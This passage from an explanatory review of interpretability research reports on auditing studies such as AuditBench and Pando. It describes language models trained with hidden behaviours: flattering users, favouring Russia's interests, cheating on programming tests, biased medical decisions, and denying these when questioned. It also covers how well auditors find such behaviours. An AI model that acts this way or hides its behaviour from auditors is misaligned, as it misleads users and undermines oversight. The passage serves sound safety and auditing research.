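Gradients measure how much a tiny change in each field would change the output, and relevance patching is a related method. The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the model into the words they would produce if they were the model's final activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once. Circuit tracing uses transcoders to map how such features affect one another.

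Only gradients and relevance patching reliably did better than having no extra information. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores that each method gave to individual fields in the car decisions. With relevance patching, whether the rule used a field explained about 56% of the variation in these scores. With the logit lens, it explained about 2%, while which field it was explained 47%. The logit lens scores mostly reflected what could be decoded from the network, such as the mention of a car's colour in the input, and hardly reflected whether the network used that information in its decision.

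Even the best method often failed on complicated rules. When a rule used four fields, relevance patching raised the field score from 34% to 57% but raised accuracy only from 57% to 61%. Knowing which fields matter isn't enough to predict decisions if the cutoffs are wrong.

### Finding hidden behaviours and planted biases

Zhong and colleagues' investigator had a known target, a rule about ten fields, but an auditor of a real model may not know what kind of problem to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

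In each run, a language model acting as investigator questioned one of the models and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator had one extra tool per run and did 16 runs on each model with each tool.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary conversation | Behaviour found | Behaviour missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% | 42.0% |
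| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Changing activations along an "honesty" direction | 22.3% | 77.7% |

The three most successful tools used another language model to write varied prompts, and none of them needed access to activations. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary conversation.

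The honesty direction reduced success because it often made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Every model in the trial had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator was allowed ten guesses, so the table can't show how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. Measuring that would require some of the 56 models to have no hidden behaviour.

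Tools that use activations did help with some behaviours. One set of models gave answers that were sceptical of laws regulating AI. For one version of these models, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But relevant evidence didn't always lead to the right guess. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

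In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases closer to those that worry hospitals. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions so that one bias made a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis more likely for women, another led to aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third led to low doses for Asian patients. They also included versions of the questions without the demographic detail, so that the models would respond to that detail rather than prefer one answer regardless of it.

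An automated auditor then investigated 163 of these models, and a judge scored its description of each model's bias from 1 to 5. The auditor did best on racial bias and worst on age bias. All the tools that use activations helped with racial bias, but changing activations along an honesty direction lowered the average score for age bias by 0.21. Without such tools, the auditor scored higher on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). As in Pando, the easiest rules to find were those the models would state themselves.

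### Are planted mechanisms easier to find than natural ones?

These success rates might be too optimistic. Developers usually plant a behaviour through brief training on a single subject, whereas a natural bias would come from small influences spread across a huge dataset. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 models with planted behaviours to those of the original models. Even on unrelated text, the differences revealed the subject of the extra training. The researchers think these traces are artificially strong, and advise developers to mix as much unrelated data as possible into the training.

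In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food, in small language models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but the chance of finding the habit still varied greatly depending on the training method.

In one comparison, activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained directly to have it, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating the answers of a model with the planted habit. When the researchers worked the habit into part of the model's original training, which is more realistic, the oracles identified it 10.8% of the time. A success rate from one training method may therefore be weak evidence of the rate for another method, or for a bias that arose naturally.

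Mixing in unrelated data made the habit substantially harder to find in only two of eight comparisons. It made the habit easier to find in two and made little difference in the other four. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models trained in several ways, including models that learned by imitation, which are cheap to make and hard to audit.

Zhong and colleagues reply that failures are informative even if planted rules are easy to find, because a method that can't find a simple planted rule is unlikely to find a subtler natural one. This is reasonable, but it assumes that planting a rule makes it easier to find. The training that plants the rule can also damage the model and make the rule harder to find.

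Wang and colleagues found such damage in Zhong and colleagues' models, which had become worse at general conversation. They retrained 80 of the models on the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but the damage may have caused some of the logit lens's failures in Pando. The relationship doesn't hold everywhere. One similar tool revealed less about the medical models with a gender bias when they had kept more of their conversational ability.

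To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues average the planted model's weights with the original's:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × planted weights

When q is 1, the model is fully planted. In one model with the age bias, lowering q from 1 raised medical accuracy from 82% of the original model's level towards 97%. The bias was about as strong at 0.8 as at 1, but at 0.6 or below it was too weak to count as planted. Averaging makes a planted model behave more like an ordinary one, but it can't show that a natural bias would have the same internal form.

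### When the evidence allows several explanations

When researchers test a method on a network whose workings are known, they can check its conclusions against those workings. On other networks, they have to ask whether their question is identifiable, meaning that all the explanations that fit the evidence lead to the same answer. If the question isn't identifiable, more data of the same kind can't settle it, as in the example of the red and blue drivers.

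There are two common reasons why several explanations fit, and they need different remedies. One is underspecification, in which the observations are too few or too alike to choose between models. Suppose a researcher has a lending network's scores for incomes of 0, 1 and 2, and they are 0, 2 and 4. The formula S = 2Z fits perfectly, but so does

S = 2Z + cZ(Z − 1)(Z − 2)

for any value of c, because the extra term is zero at all three incomes. At an income of 3, the score is 6 if c is 0, 12 if c is 1, and 0 if c is −1.

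*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the kinds of explanation allowed. If the researcher considers only straight lines, S = 2Z is the only one that fits. The researcher should report this restriction as an assumption. Anyone who can run the network can test the assumption by submitting an income of 3. If researchers can neither justify a restriction nor obtain new observations, they can instead use Fisher and colleagues' range of well-fitting surrogates.

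The other reason is overdetermination, in which the network has several internal routes that are each sufficient for the output. An earlier example was S = 2Z − max(a, b), where a and b are both 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else. The penalty could be explained as going through a, through b, or through both. A common test is to set everything an explanation leaves out to zero and see whether the scores stay the same. All three explanations pass, because either activation is enough to cause the penalty.

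Restricting the explanations doesn't help here, because a preference for the simplest one rules out "both", the correct answer, and leaves a tie between "only a" and "only b". The researcher can instead test the network on different inputs. Setting a to 1 for a member of group 0 lowers the score by a point, which "only b" can't explain. Setting b to 1 rules out "only a" in the same way. The paper proves that this works for a nearly identical network with two copies of its input.

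The example is easy because the researcher already knows where to look. A large network may process different inputs through different routes, and finding the interventions that separate these routes is an open problem. Interventions also can't make up for an unrestricted choice of explanations. Sutter and colleagues used a demanding test, swapping activations between inputs, but their maps were flexible enough to fit the results anyway.

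Some researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that concepts extracted from a network have helped chess grandmasters improve, and that changing activations can make a language model refuse requests, without proof that the explanation is unique. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests methods partly on models with known computations, but its scoring accepts a different set of internal connections if that set reproduces the model's behaviour on new cases.

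Joshi and colleagues reply that success under the tested conditions doesn't show when a method will stop working. Two explanations can give the same predictions on every test so far but different ones for the next applicant, as the formulas for S do at an income of 3. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a method judged only by its usefulness can still produce false findings if nobody compares it with a null.

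How far the possible explanations must be narrowed down depends on the question. In all three explanations of the network with two routes, an internal record of group membership lowers the score. We can therefore conclude that the network uses group membership without knowing the route, and a regulator may need nothing more. But an engineer who wants to remove the penalty needs to know the route, because disabling a or b alone would change no one's score.
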